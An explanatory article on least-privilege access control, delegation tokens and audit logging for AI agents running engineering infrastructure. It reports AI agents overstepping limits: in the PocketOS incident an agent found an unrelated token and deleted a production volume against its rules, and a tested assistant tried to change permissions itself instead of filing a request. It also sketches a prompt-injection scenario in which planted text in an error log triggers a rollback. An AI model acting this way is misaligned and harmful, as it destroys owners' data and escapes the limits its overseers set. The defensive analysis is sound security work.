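# Least-privilege access control and audit logging for AI-operated engineering infrastructure

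## Accounts, permissions, access lists and logs

Access control determines what each person and program may do in a computer system. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder that still supplies much of the field's vocabulary, uses an airline as an example. A booking clerk can make or cancel a reservation for any passenger whose name the clerk can supply. A gate clerk can also print the passenger list for their own flights. The airline may want to keep that list from booking clerks so that a police request for it goes to a manager of the right rank.

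Companies that run online services depend on engineering infrastructure, which includes servers, databases and the systems that release new software. They used to give access to engineers and to scripts that engineers had written, and now they also give it to AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with little or no human direction between steps. A tool is anything the surrounding code will run when the model calls it, such as a shell command or a database query. Infrastructure is AI-operated to the extent that agents write and deploy its code, restore its failed services or administer its databases.

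### Agents on live systems

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that a small team at OpenAI spent five months building an internal product for which Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote all the code, including the tests and release tooling. The work came to about a million lines and some 1,500 merged pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code). People may review a change but don't have to, and the agents often merge their own changes. Single runs regularly last more than six hours, often overnight.

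Repairing failed services is a second use for AI agents, and most of the figures on it come from companies that sell them. Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) reports that the company's on-call agent covers more than 3,000 internal services and has processed over 1.5 million incidents, resolving "up to 50%" of them without a human, which leaves the average unknown. In March Microsoft had counted about 35,000 incidents mitigated, so either use grew very fast or the two announcements count different things. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a similar agent that starts investigating when an alert comes in, at any hour. One customer, Western Governors University, used it to trace a disruption to the configuration of a single function and resolved the fault in 28 minutes, compared with an estimated two hours without the agent.

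The research literature is much more modest. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) audited 22 language-model systems for running services and graded each by what it did under evaluation, not by what its designers intended. Fourteen only advised a person, six could look things up but change nothing, and two could change a system within tight limits. Neither of those two is supported by a controlled trial in production. The audit excludes marketing claims, so it does not refute Microsoft's figures, but it does show that there is little published evidence for unsupervised repair.

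*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) describes eight incidents over ten days in a system that sends marketing messages for business clients. Pinto, an engineer, worked on them with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On the development machine, the agent had the same access as a developer. In production, it could search some of the logs, inspect but not restart the server cluster, and write database queries that a person then ran through a read-only connection. Five of the incidents arose from processes competing for the same data or capacity, and in all five the agent lacked access it needed. For example, by the time a colleague had run a query about a lock, the lock could already be gone. Four of the five also involved a mistake in the agent's reasoning, so missing access explains only part of the trouble. One engineer's report on one company also cannot show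 how common the pattern is.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

Pinto's arrangement shows two checks that people often confuse. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines whether that party may do what it requested. Some of the log collections required a login through a web browser, which the agent did not have, so it failed authentication. The server cluster accepted the agent's connection but did not authorize it to restart anything. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, insist on the distinction because an agent can pass authentication and still exceed what anyone asked it to do.

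A principal is the person, program or agent that goes through both checks and can hold permissions and be held accountable for using them. Saltzer and Schroeder call it the "unit of accountability". A permission is a principal's right to perform one kind of operation on one resource, so reading a table and writing to it require separate permissions.

Principals usually present a token with each request instead of proving their identity again. A token is a digital credential that lets whoever presents it use the permissions attached to it. The simplest kind is an API key, a fixed string that a program sends with its requests. Surapani and colleagues point out that possession of the key is enough, and the receiving system cannot distinguish the intended agent from an intruder who has copied it. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving an application limited access, improves on this because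 its tokens can expire and can carry a "scope", such as permission to send email. However, the scope does not specify which email, to whom or for what task. Some newer tokens also require the sender to prove control of a secret key, which makes a stolen copy less useful.

A program that needs its own access usually gets a service account, which belongs to the program rather than to a person. Conventional service accounts suit stable programs that use a known set of resources. Agents often have no service account and use a person's account instead. Pinto's agent recorded its code changes under the engineer's identity, and the only trace of its involvement was an optional line naming it as co-author. Of 1,019 changes over four months, 293 carried a line crediting an AI tool, but only two of the five developers used the line, so the true number is higher and nobody can recover it from that record.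 Vendors have begun to sell agents that have their own identities. Microsoft's *Bring Your Own GitHub App* describes connecting the on-call agent to a company's code through "a governed service identity, not a personal token". At its Ignite conference in 2026, Microsoft gave the agent its own identity in Entra, Microsoft's directory of accounts.

### The access matrix

For example, a small company that sells appointment-booking software to dental clinics might have three principals. Ana is an engineer. The deployment agent releases new versions of the software, and the on-call agent responds when something breaks.

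They share five resources. The staging database is a test copy filled with invented data. The production database supports the live service. The customer-records table is part of the production database and holds patients' names, telephone numbers and reasons for visiting. It has its own column below because it is far more sensitive than the rest. The deployment pipeline automatically tests each new version and puts it live. The audit log is a protected record of who did what, to which resource, when, and under whose authority.

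| | Staging database | Production database | Customer-records table | Deployment pipeline | Audit log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | read, write, alter | read | read | start, roll back | read |
| **Deployment agent** | read, write, alter | alter | | start, roll back | |
| **On-call agent** | read | read, restart | | roll back | |

"Alter" means changing the structure of tables, and "roll back" means returning to the previous version of the software. The permissions to read and alter the production database exclude the customer-records table. None of the three can write to the audit log, because the systems themselves add the entries.

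An empty cell means that access is refused. Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles include this rule as "fail-safe defaults", which means a system should base access on permission rather than exclusion. If the company forgets to grant a permission, somebody complains within the day, but it may never find out about access it forgot to forbid.

A table of this kind is called an access matrix. *Protection* (Lampson, 1971) introduced it, with a row for each "domain" (a context in which a program runs, with its own powers; here, one per principal) and a column for each object that needs protecting. The matrix also records who can change it. A domain marked "owner" of an object can add permissions on that object to any row, and a permission can carry a copy flag, which lets its holder pass it on. In Lampson's example, the first domain owns a file and has given two others the right to read it.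 Only one of them received the right with the flag, so the other can read the file but cannot pass the right on. Lampson included the flag because, without it, nothing would stop a half-debugged subordinate program from giving access away. At the booking company, if Ana owns the staging database, she can grant the on-call agent write permission without the flag, and the agent then cannot pass that permission to another agent.

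The power to edit the table matters more than any single cell. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether a user named O'Hara could get at a certain file in any way. Answering that requires checking whether O'Hara has permission to access the file, whether O'Hara can change the file's permissions, whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on. Similarly, the deployment agent's empty cell under customer records protects the patients only if the agent cannot fill it in.

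### Access lists, capabilities and rules

In a company of any size, the matrix would have thousands of rows and columns, nearly all of it blank, so nobody stores it whole. Storing each column with its resource gives an access list, which records which principals hold which permissions on that resource. The list for the customer-records table has a single entry, which gives Ana read permission. Storing each row with its principal gives a set of capabilities. The on-call agent would hold one to read the staging database, one to read and restart the production database, and one to roll back a release.

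Access lists and capabilities hold the same information, but they make different questions easy to answer. Ana can find out who can read patients' records by looking at one access list, whereas with capabilities she would have to check what every principal in the company holds. If she wants to know what the on-call agent could damage, she can look at the agent's capabilities instead of searching the access list of every resource.

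To check a request against an access list, the system must know who is asking and look up the name. A capability removes that need because, as Saltzer and Schroeder define it, it is an "unforgeable ticket" whose presentation is itself proof of authorization. Lampson's capabilities are stored in memory that only the core of the operating system can write to, so a program can use a capability but cannot create one. Modern tokens resemble capabilities in that presenting them is often enough. But a token is a string of characters that can be copied, even when a digital signature prevents forgery. Tokens turn up in log files and shared code, and an agent can also put one into the text that its model reads and writes. Many systems combine the two forms by having the agent present a token to show who it is, then having the database look up that name in an access list.

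Filling in cells one by one soon becomes unworkable, so companies write rules that fill them. Role-based rules attach permissions to a role, such as "engineer", and a principal receives them by holding the role. When the booking company hires a second engineer, assigning that role fills the new engineer's whole row. Attribute-based rules grant or deny access based on facts about the requester, the resource, the action and the circumstances. Such a rule could let the on-call agent restart the production database only while an alert is open, so the content of that cell would change whenever an alert opened or closed.

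### What agents change

These arrangements were developed for people, who work slowly and can explain themselves, and for scripts, which follow the same instructions every time. Least privilege, the rule that a principal holds only the permissions its present task needs and only while it needs them, depends on somebody being able to work out those needs. For a script, an engineer can read the code. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, observe that an agent has no fixed program to read, because it composes its steps as it goes, and that the right permissions become known only once someone has stated the task. In their example, an agent told to comment on a particular issue in a code repository needs to write only in one comment box, and the next request, to summarise the same issue, calls for different permissions. Booth,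 Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, ask industry how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. The speed of agents adds to the difficulty. Lopopolo's team kept few checks that could block a merge, because the agents produced far more than the engineers had attention for, and Lopopolo argues that this is acceptable because mistakes are easy to correct. That may be true of an internal product's code, but a deleted production table is harder to recover from. Text that an agent comes across while working can also change what it does next.

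That last weakness is called prompt injection. The model receives text as material to read but follows it as an instruction. This is hard to prevent because agents need to act on some of what they read to be useful. An agent has to learn how to use a tool from its documentation, and it may rightly follow a reference from one issue to another to finish a summary. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish the harmful case from the useful one by where the text came from and how far it shifts the task. They compare the problem to a web page that loads code from elsewhere. Browsers know the address such code came from and restrict what it can do, but agents mostly lack both protections. Training the model to resist helps, but if it refuses correctly 99 times in 100, an attacker can still search for the remaining case. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat the model's output as a request and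 have code outside the model decide whether to grant it.

Suppose someone types a false maintenance note into the "reason for visit" box on the booking company's form, with instructions to roll back the latest release and then copy the customer records. The form fails, the text lands in an error log, and the on-call agent reads the log while looking for the fault. If the model follows the instructions, both requests go out with the agent's genuine token, so authentication succeeds. The system refuses to copy the records because the agent doesn't have that permission. It carries out the rollback because the agent does have permission for that, and nothing in the request shows that the instruction came from an outsider.

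## Least privilege: what it demands and how to measure it

In the case of the false maintenance note, the on-call agent's permissions limited what the outsider could achieve. Least privilege is a rule for setting those permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975 that every program and every user should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

They valued the rule mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer privileged programs to interfere with one another, and fewer to examine after somebody misuses a privilege. If a patient's record leaks from the booking company, investigators can start with Ana's account, because only she is on the access list for that table.

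Saltzer and Schroeder's paper lists eight design principles, including least privilege and the fail-safe defaults described above. Economy of mechanism means keeping the protection code small enough to inspect line by line, because normal use rarely reveals an unwanted way in. Open design means that security depends on keys, which are easy to guard, and never on keeping the design secret. Least common mechanism means minimizing the machinery that users share, since information can leak through it. Psychological acceptability means making protections easy enough that people apply them correctly out of habit. The other two are complete mediation and separation of privilege. The paper presents all eight as warnings, so a design that breaks one needs a closer look but may still be sound.

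### How it differs from related rules

Complete mediation means the system checks every access to every object for authority. A company can achieve this and still ignore least privilege. If the deployment agent held every permission in the matrix, the database could check each of its requests and every check would pass. Christodorescu and colleagues treat the two principles separately in their table of eleven real attacks on agents. One attack on Devin and one on Cursor, both coding agents, violated least privilege but not complete mediation, while an attack on Microsoft Copilot violated both.

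Separation of privilege means that an operation needs two keys, held by different people or programs, as with a bank's safe-deposit box. A single accident or deception is then not enough to carry out the operation. The booking company could require both Ana and a manager to approve every export of customer records. But if neither ever needs to export records, the two together still have more access than least privilege allows.

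The military need-to-know rule limits who may learn a piece of information, and Saltzer and Schroeder call it an example of least privilege. Least privilege also applies to the on-call agent's permission to restart the production database, since an unnecessary restart can take the clinics offline. Need-to-know doesn't cover that permission because a restart reveals no information.

Zero trust is a security approach that gives requests no extra trust for coming from a particular place, such as the office network, and keeps verifying whoever sends them. It is broader than least privilege, which Surapani and colleagues list as one of its principles, along with continuous verification. If the booking company's access lists were exactly right but its database let any office computer stay logged in for months, the company would satisfy least privilege but not zero trust.

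### Five levels for agents

Developers often start by giving an agent a wide range of tools and credentials, because flexibility makes it useful. Surapani and colleagues argue that restricting the tool list is too coarse a remedy, and they define least privilege at five levels. An alert about a slow database at the booking company can illustrate all five.

Least privilege applies at five levels, and the top one is which tools the model can see. The on-call agent has no reason to email patients, so the harness, which is the code around the model that runs its tool calls, leaves out the email tool. The second level is whether the current step needs the tool the model has picked. While the agent is only reading logs, it does not need to restart anything. The third is the arguments of the call. A restart should name only the database in the alert. The fourth is the data that a tool returns. A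 log of slow queries may contain patients' names, which the system can remove before the model reads the text. The last is the authority that the agent passes on. If it starts a sub-agent to search the logs, the sub-agent should only be able to search logs.

The lower levels matter most when a tool is very general. An agent whose only tool is a command line can do almost anything with it. Restricting that agent requires checking the commands it runs (see "Checking each action an agent takes") or limiting the credentials those commands can reach.

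### Counting unused permissions

A company can measure its departure from least privilege by comparing what a principal holds with what it uses. The permission gap is the share of granted permissions that go unused:

permission gap = 1 − (permissions used ÷ permissions granted)

Suppose the booking company had first given the on-call agent a ready-made administrator role with 120 permissions and, according to the logs, the agent used nine of them in its first three months. The gap is 1 − 9/120, or 92.5%.

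Use is only a rough measure of need. The agent may have to restore a backup once a year, and three months of logs will make that permission look unnecessary. The rollback that an outsider provoked also counts as use, although nobody needed it. The gap also depends on how finely the system divides its permissions. If a database vendor splits "manage tables" into twenty parts, the gap changes even though the agent can still do the same things. The gap also doesn't count excess access within a permission the agent uses, such as when it can restart every database but only ever restarts one.

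A more serious fault is that the count treats all permissions as equally dangerous. One unused right to delete a database can matter more than a hundred unused rights to read system settings. To correct this, the company can weight each permission by the worst damage it allows. In the invented figures below, the right to delete the production database has a weight of 1,000 and every other permission has a weight of 1. The deployment agent's one unused permission is the right to delete that database.

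| | Granted | Used | Permission gap | Total weight of unused permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **On-call agent** | 120 | 9 | 92.5% | 111 |
| **Deployment agent** | 10 | 9 | 10% | 1,000 |

Based on the weights, Ana should start with the deployment agent, where she has to remove just one permission. If she went by the gap instead, she would start with the on-call agent and might never get to the deployment agent. She should compare the totals and not convert them into percentages, because the unused permissions' shares of each agent's total weight, 92.5% and 99.1%, look much the same.

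Choosing the weights takes judgement. Surapani and colleagues propose scoring each request an agent makes, partly by the kind of action (reading, writing, deleting, sending, deploying or transferring) and partly by the resource, with production systems, regulated data and financial accounts among the riskier ones. The same two factors can be used to weight permissions. The weight should also reflect whether anyone can undo the action, so a deletion that takes effect after two days should weigh less than an immediate one. Permission to edit an access list should weigh as much as the highest-weighted permission its holder could add.

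The total is still only a guide, because weights on single permissions do not capture how permissions interact. Two permissions to delete the same database do not double the possible loss. Permission to read patients' records and permission to send email are worse together than their separate weights suggest, because an agent with both could leak the records. Surapani and colleagues describe a related problem, in which an agent pieces together sensitive information from sources it is allowed to read individually.

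### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume (a unit of disk storage) at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services, and says he did not know it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single request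 containing the token, the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

The volume held live customer data, and its backups appeared to have been deleted with it. Railway's documentation had warned in February that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The latest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. Crane restored it, but on Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. He spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

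Early press coverage repeated this version. According to a report collected in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), both the database and its backups were wiped and recovery was expected to take weeks. In fact, Railway had the data back by the end of the weekend. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib (2026) that his team restored it within 30 minutes of his getting in touch with Crane. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway employee Abdelwahab, explains that the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

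Crane confirmed the recovery, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described it as apparently complete, though Railway is the only source for the claim that every record came back. The harm was about two days of disruption and a lot of manual work, with probably no permanent loss of bookings, but Crane could not have known on the Saturday that it would be this limited.

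The two sides also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens had no scopes and that each was "effectively root". Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens already existed. A customer could limit a token to a workspace, a project or an environment within a project, and could give outside applications more detailed permissions through OAuth. This token covered the whole account, the broadest option. He conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work needed. This is a failure of what Saltzer and Schroeder call psychological acceptability.

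Crane was wrong about scopes in general, but a narrower version of his complaint holds. The workspace, project and environment scopes limit where a token works, but Abdelwahab describes no limit on what it can do there. A token for the production environment could presumably both manage web addresses and delete the production volume.

Railway's main change was to delay deletion. Railway's *Restore Deleted Volumes* (2025) had announced that customers could restore a volume for 48 hours after deleting it through the dashboard. The agent had used an older route, through the programming interface, which lacked the delay. Railway has since extended the delay to that route (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026), and Abdelwahab adds that the company now delays deleting backups too. He also recommends that agents connect through a newer service with short-lived tokens, access only to projects the customer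 has picked, and a fixed set of tools. A fixed set of tools restricts what the agent can see, but a permitted tool can still do damage when the agent gives it the wrong argument, so his claim that with those tools "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" goes too far.

### Which safeguard would have been enough?

Written instructions did not prevent the deletion. Crane's project rules, like Cursor's own, told the agent not to run destructive commands unless a user asked for them. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of why it acted, because a model writes such an explanation afterwards and may have made up a reason that fits the record. But the list quotes one of the rules, which suggests that the model had them in its input and deleted the volume anyway.

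A separate staging environment did not help either, because the token worked in both environments. Keeping the token out of files that the agent could read would have blocked this route, but nobody can tell whether the agent would then have given up or found another credential.

A narrower token would have prevented the deletion if it had blocked either access to production or the ability to delete volumes. A token limited to the staging environment would have blocked access to production, and one limited to managing web addresses would have blocked deleting volumes. A token scoped to the production project would have blocked neither, so the advice to "use a scoped token" is incomplete.

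Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. Typing the volume's name would not qualify, since the agent could supply the name as easily as it supplied the identifier. Requiring a person to approve the deletion through a separate channel could have stopped it, if the request had clearly shown that the volume belonged to production. "Temporary access, human approval and emergency access" covers how well people review such requests.

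The 48-hour delay would not have stopped the agent from deleting the volume, but it would have let Crane undo the deletion, since he contacted Railway within ten minutes. The delay may not cover every way of destroying data, though. In *Production Data Loss*, a May post on Railway's support forum, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help after replacing a database volume by mistake. The reply distinguished deleting a volume, which has the delay, from wiping it. In August, Railway still warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and advised customers to export separate copies of their data.

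Backups stored elsewhere would have limited the permanent loss to whatever had changed since the last copy. Railway's off-site copies eventually did this, but the rental firms still faced disruption that Saturday because nobody at PocketOS knew that Railway could restore from them. The disruption would have been much shorter if PocketOS had kept its own backup and practised restoring it.

### The argument for least privilege

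Least privilege is based on the premise that any principal will sometimes do something its owner does not want. People make mistakes, intruders steal tokens and outsiders trick programs. This premise is hard to dispute for agents. The agent at PocketOS erred without an attacker misleading it, and better training makes such errors rarer but does not rule them out.

A principal's permissions limit the damage it can do only if the system checks every request, so least privilege depends on complete mediation. It also requires an accurate count of what the principal can reach. The PocketOS agent was nominally working in staging, but its real permissions included those of every token it could find and read.

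A permission the task does not need can therefore add to the damage and contributes nothing to the work. The company should remove it if doing without it costs less than keeping it. If *p* is the chance of misuse in a year, *D* is the damage and *c* is the yearly cost of doing without the permission, this is true when *p* × *D* is greater than *c*.

For example, if the deployment agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of wrongly deleting the production database, and the deletion would cost €2 million, the expected loss is €2,000 a year. The agent never needs to delete the database, so removing the permission costs almost nothing. If the agent has the same chance of misusing a permission to read staging logs, and the damage would be €100, the expected loss is ten cents a year, which is less than the cost of the minute Ana would spend removing the permission. Nobody has good figures for *p*,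 but *D* varies so widely between permissions that even a poor guess will usually rank the most dangerous ones first.

This last premise is the weakest, because *c* can be large. In Pinto's debugging incidents, described earlier, the agent lacked access it needed in five of eight cases. A company that withholds too much access has longer outages, and its engineers may respond by giving the agent their own credentials.

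### When nobody knows what the agent will need

The strongest objection is that, as noted earlier, nobody can list an agent's needs until someone gives it a task. Phone apps avoid this problem because their developers know what the apps do and can declare the permissions at installation. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the problem returns whenever the user gives the agent another task. The system can clear the agent's memory and work out new permissions, which is safe but discards what the agent has learned. Otherwise it has to extend the permissions while the agent's input still contains text from strangers, which might influence the extension. Christodorescu and colleagues regard this as an unsolved research problem.

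One reply is that a company can rule out some permissions without a full list of what an agent needs. Nobody could have predicted every file that the PocketOS agent would need to read, but a routine task in staging plainly did not require deleting a production volume. The most damaging permissions are often the easiest to exclude because few tasks need them. A company that excludes them and freely allows harmless reads still grants more than the least possible set, but it removes most of the weighted excess.

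Surapani and colleagues argue that if nobody can know an agent's needs in advance, the system should not grant it broad permissions at the start of a task. The agent can begin with a credential that only proves which program it is, and the system can authorize each action once it has seen the request. At that point the system has the exact operation and its target, but it still has to determine whether the operation serves the task. There is no widely adopted way to express a task's purpose in terms that a database or server could enforce.

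A company can also reduce the damage a permission allows and then grant that permission more freely. If every deletion waits 48 hours, giving an agent permission to delete is less risky. But this doesn't work for actions that nobody can take back, such as sending patients' records to an outside address.

The objection still mostly holds when a permission is dangerous and sometimes needed urgently. When a process locks a table that the clinics depend on, the on-call agent may need to kill it immediately, and killing the wrong one could interrupt a payment. Ana cannot settle this by counting unused permissions. Surapani and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate least-privilege systems, and they propose recording wrongly refused requests, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. If the booking company counted only the attacks prevented, removing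 any permission from the on-call agent would look like an improvement.

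## Whose authority an agent acts with

When Ana asks the deployment agent to release a new version, the pipeline could check Ana's permissions, the agent's, or both. Which permissions the pipeline can check depends on how the agent identifies itself. The agent can log in as Ana, use its own account with fixed permissions, or identify itself as the agent while showing that it is working for Ana. The last option is called delegation, in which one principal lets another act with some of its authority.

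### Logging in as the user

Letting an agent act with its user's own authority takes the least setup. A coding agent on Ana's laptop can use her files, saved passwords and open connections as soon as she starts it. The customer database receives Ana's credential, with no sign that a program sent it. The agent can reach whatever Ana can, so it could read the patients' records even if she only asked it to correct a spelling mistake. Ana is formally responsible for everything that happens under her name, but nobody can tell which actions she took herself. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that a log entry under an employee's name has at least three explanations. The employee may have acted, an agent may have acted at the employee's request, or the agent may have taken an unexpected route to finish its task.

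NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, argues against sharing passwords with agents because doing so breaks the link between an action and whoever took it. Banks and hospitals need proof of that link strong enough that no one can later deny the action. An agent with a person's whole account can also do things the person neither understood nor agreed to. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026) quotes Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture: "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles."

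The NIST post also objects to long-lived keys. Many agents exist only briefly, but developers give them keys that keep working long afterwards. The agents carry these keys across networks and tools, and developers leave copies in unprotected files, like the one where the PocketOS agent found its token. NIST warns that an agent with narrow access may still look for forgotten credentials. It recommends tokens that expire quickly, allow few operations and work at only one service, and notes that existing standards provide them.

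### Giving the agent its own account

If the deployment agent has its own account, the database receives the agent's name and can treat the agent differently from Ana. The agent can reach whatever is in its own row of the access matrix, whoever asked it to act. The log shows which agent acted but not who requested the action, so the company may have no record of that person. It can still hold the agent's sponsor, the named person answerable for the agent, to account (see "Updating access lists when an AI agent is reassigned").

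The main weakness is that anyone who can send the agent a message can try to use its permissions. Suppose Ben answers the clinics' phone calls and has no permissions in the matrix. If he persuades the deployment agent to start a release, the pipeline will accept the request, because the agent is allowed to start releases.

An agent may also misuse its account without anyone intending it. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a first-hand column on a trade news site, describes a test of an assistant that filed requests for access. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request form and tried within seconds to change the permissions itself. If an assistant like this has an administrator's account, the change goes through, and the log records only that an administrator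 made it.

Giving an agent its own account is still the right choice for work that nobody requests. When an alert triggers the on-call agent, it isn't acting for any user, so it needs some permissions of its own. The alert can limit when the agent uses them.

### Acting on a user's behalf

*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group with contributors from Google, Amazon and IBM, recommends keeping an agent's own rights separate from those it exercises for someone else. When the agent acts for a user, its token should name both the agent and the user. This requires a reliable way for the agent to prove which program it is, and a way to combine that proof with the user's authority.

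SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) provides the proof. When the deployment agent starts, it requests an identity from a SPIFFE service on the same machine. The service gathers evidence about the agent, such as the machine it runs on, the system account that started it and the software image it came from, and compares this evidence with an entry the company registered in advance. This check is called attestation. If the evidence matches, the service issues a signed identity document that expires soon, often within an hour. The agent renews the document for as long as it runs, so no developer has to store a password with the program.

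Attestation identifies the program making a request but not the reason for the request. An agent that has read malicious instructions is still the same program on the same machine, so it passes. The Coalition for Secure AI also wants high-risk agents to prove that their code and model match a signed description. That would reveal whether an attacker had replaced the model, but not whether an attacker had given it malicious instructions.

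OAuth token exchange, a standard from 2020, combines the agent's identity with Ana's. For a release of version 4.2, it could work as follows:

1. Ana signs in. The company's authorization server, which issues its tokens, gives her session a token that names her.
2. Ana asks the deployment agent to release version 4.2. The agent's harness sends the server her token and the agent's SPIFFE document, and asks for permission to start the pipeline.
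3. The server verifies both and checks whether the company's rules let this agent do this for Ana.
4. The server issues a new token. Its `sub` field, short for subject, names Ana, and its `act` field, short for actor, names the agent. Other fields limit the token to the pipeline, version 4.2 and the next five minutes.
5. The pipeline checks the signature, the expiry time and the limits. It then starts the release and logs both names.

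The harness has to keep Ana's original token away from the model, because an agent that got hold of it could log in as Ana. The coalition likewise tells companies to pass only the narrower token to the next system.

Both names are now in the log, so the company can hold Ana accountable for the request and the agent's sponsor accountable for how the agent carried it out. The log still can't show whether Ana foresaw every step. If she asked for a release and the agent chose an odd way to do it, the entry looks the same as if she had planned it that way.

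### The intersection rule

Naming both parties would achieve little if the agent could then use everything that either of them may do. The safe rule is to allow only what the user, the agent and the task all permit:

effective permissions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ task's permissions

The symbol ∩ means the intersection, or what the sets have in common. The coalition's sample policy for an agent that pays invoices has this form. It allows a payment only if the agent has the invoice role, the user is an accounts-payable analyst, the amount is no more than 5,000, the supplier is approved, and the risk score is below 70.

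Suppose Ana's release, version 4.2, adds a column to a production database table that is not part of the customer records. The task then requires starting the release, rolling it back if it fails, and altering that table.

| Operation | Ana | Deployment agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start version 4.2 | yes | yes | yes | allowed |
| Roll back version 4.2 | yes | yes | yes | allowed |
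| Alter the staging database | yes | yes | no | refused |
| Read customer records | yes | no | no | refused |
| Alter the production database | no | yes | yes | refused |

In the last row, the release needs the new column and the agent has permission to add it, but the rule blocks the change because Ana doesn't have that permission. Without the rule, Ana could make any change to the production database by asking the agent to do it, but blocking this change makes the release fail.

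The company could give Ana permission to alter production only through a release that has passed its tests. Or it could let the agent use its own permission for that one step, once the pipeline has confirmed that Ana may start the release. The second option avoids giving Ana a powerful permission, but the agent then acts with both her authority and its own, and has to keep the two separate.

The task's permissions are the hardest to specify, because a request in ordinary language describes a result, not the operations needed to reach it. In an example from Biometric Update's column, an employee named Emily asks an assistant for access to a dashboard. The system identifies which dashboard she means, then records the agent, Emily's account, the dashboard and one permitted action, which is to submit a single request for viewing access. The permission works once and expires if unused. This approach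 suits a short task better than open-ended work such as debugging.

### When one agent calls another

An agent may pass part of its task to another agent, and each transfer should leave the next agent with the same authority or less. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a property of any well-formed system of delegation. In symbols, if *E*ₙ is the authority available after the *n*th transfer, *A*ₙ is what the receiving agent may do and *T*ₙ is what its part of the task requires:

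*E*ₙ = *E*ₙ₋₁ ∩ *A*ₙ ∩ *T*ₙ

Suppose the deployment agent has started releasing version 4.2 and asks the on-call agent to watch for errors and roll the release back if they increase. Ana has authorized the deployment agent to start and roll back this release. It passes on only the authority to roll back, an action the on-call agent's own row also permits. The on-call agent can therefore roll back version 4.2 but cannot start another release.

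The on-call agent also has permission to restart the production database, but it cannot use that permission here because neither Ana nor the deployment agent has it to pass on. This restriction matters if malicious text causes the deployment agent to ask for a restart. With the delegated token, the database rejects the request. If the on-call agent can switch to its own account whenever the token lacks a permission, the database restarts and the deployment agent has gained a power that nobody gave it. The harness should therefore choose the credential based on where the request came from.

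After a second exchange, the token's `act` field names the on-call agent and can also contain the deployment agent's name, nested inside. However, under the token exchange standard, receiving systems must base access decisions only on the user and the current agent, and treat earlier agents as information only. The authorization server must therefore narrow the permissions at every exchange. If it doesn't, nothing would prompt the pipeline to catch the error. The coalition also recommends limiting the number of transfers and, when a delegation is withdrawn, cancelling all those that depend on it.

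Delegations can also branch and merge, as Surapani and colleagues note, and Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* observes that one agent may act for several principals within a single task. If Ana and a manager both contribute to a request, the cautious approach is to allow the agent only what both may do, though that could leave it with too few permissions to finish the job.

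### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described the danger of mixing two sources of authority in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A company let customers use its compiler, which kept statistics in a file in its own directory. To allow this, the operating system let the compiler write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write to them, even though the customer did not.

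A confused deputy is a program that someone misleads into using its own authority for a party that lacks it. Hardy's compiler had authority from both the customer and the company, but no way to specify which to use when it opened a file. His remedy was capabilities, the unforgeable tickets described earlier. If customers must supply a ticket for the output file instead of typing a name, they can't direct the output to the billing records, because they have no ticket for those. The compiler then uses the customer's ticket for the output and its own for the statistics. Similarly, if the deployment agent uses its own permission to add a column for Ana's release, it should not use that permission for anything else she requests.

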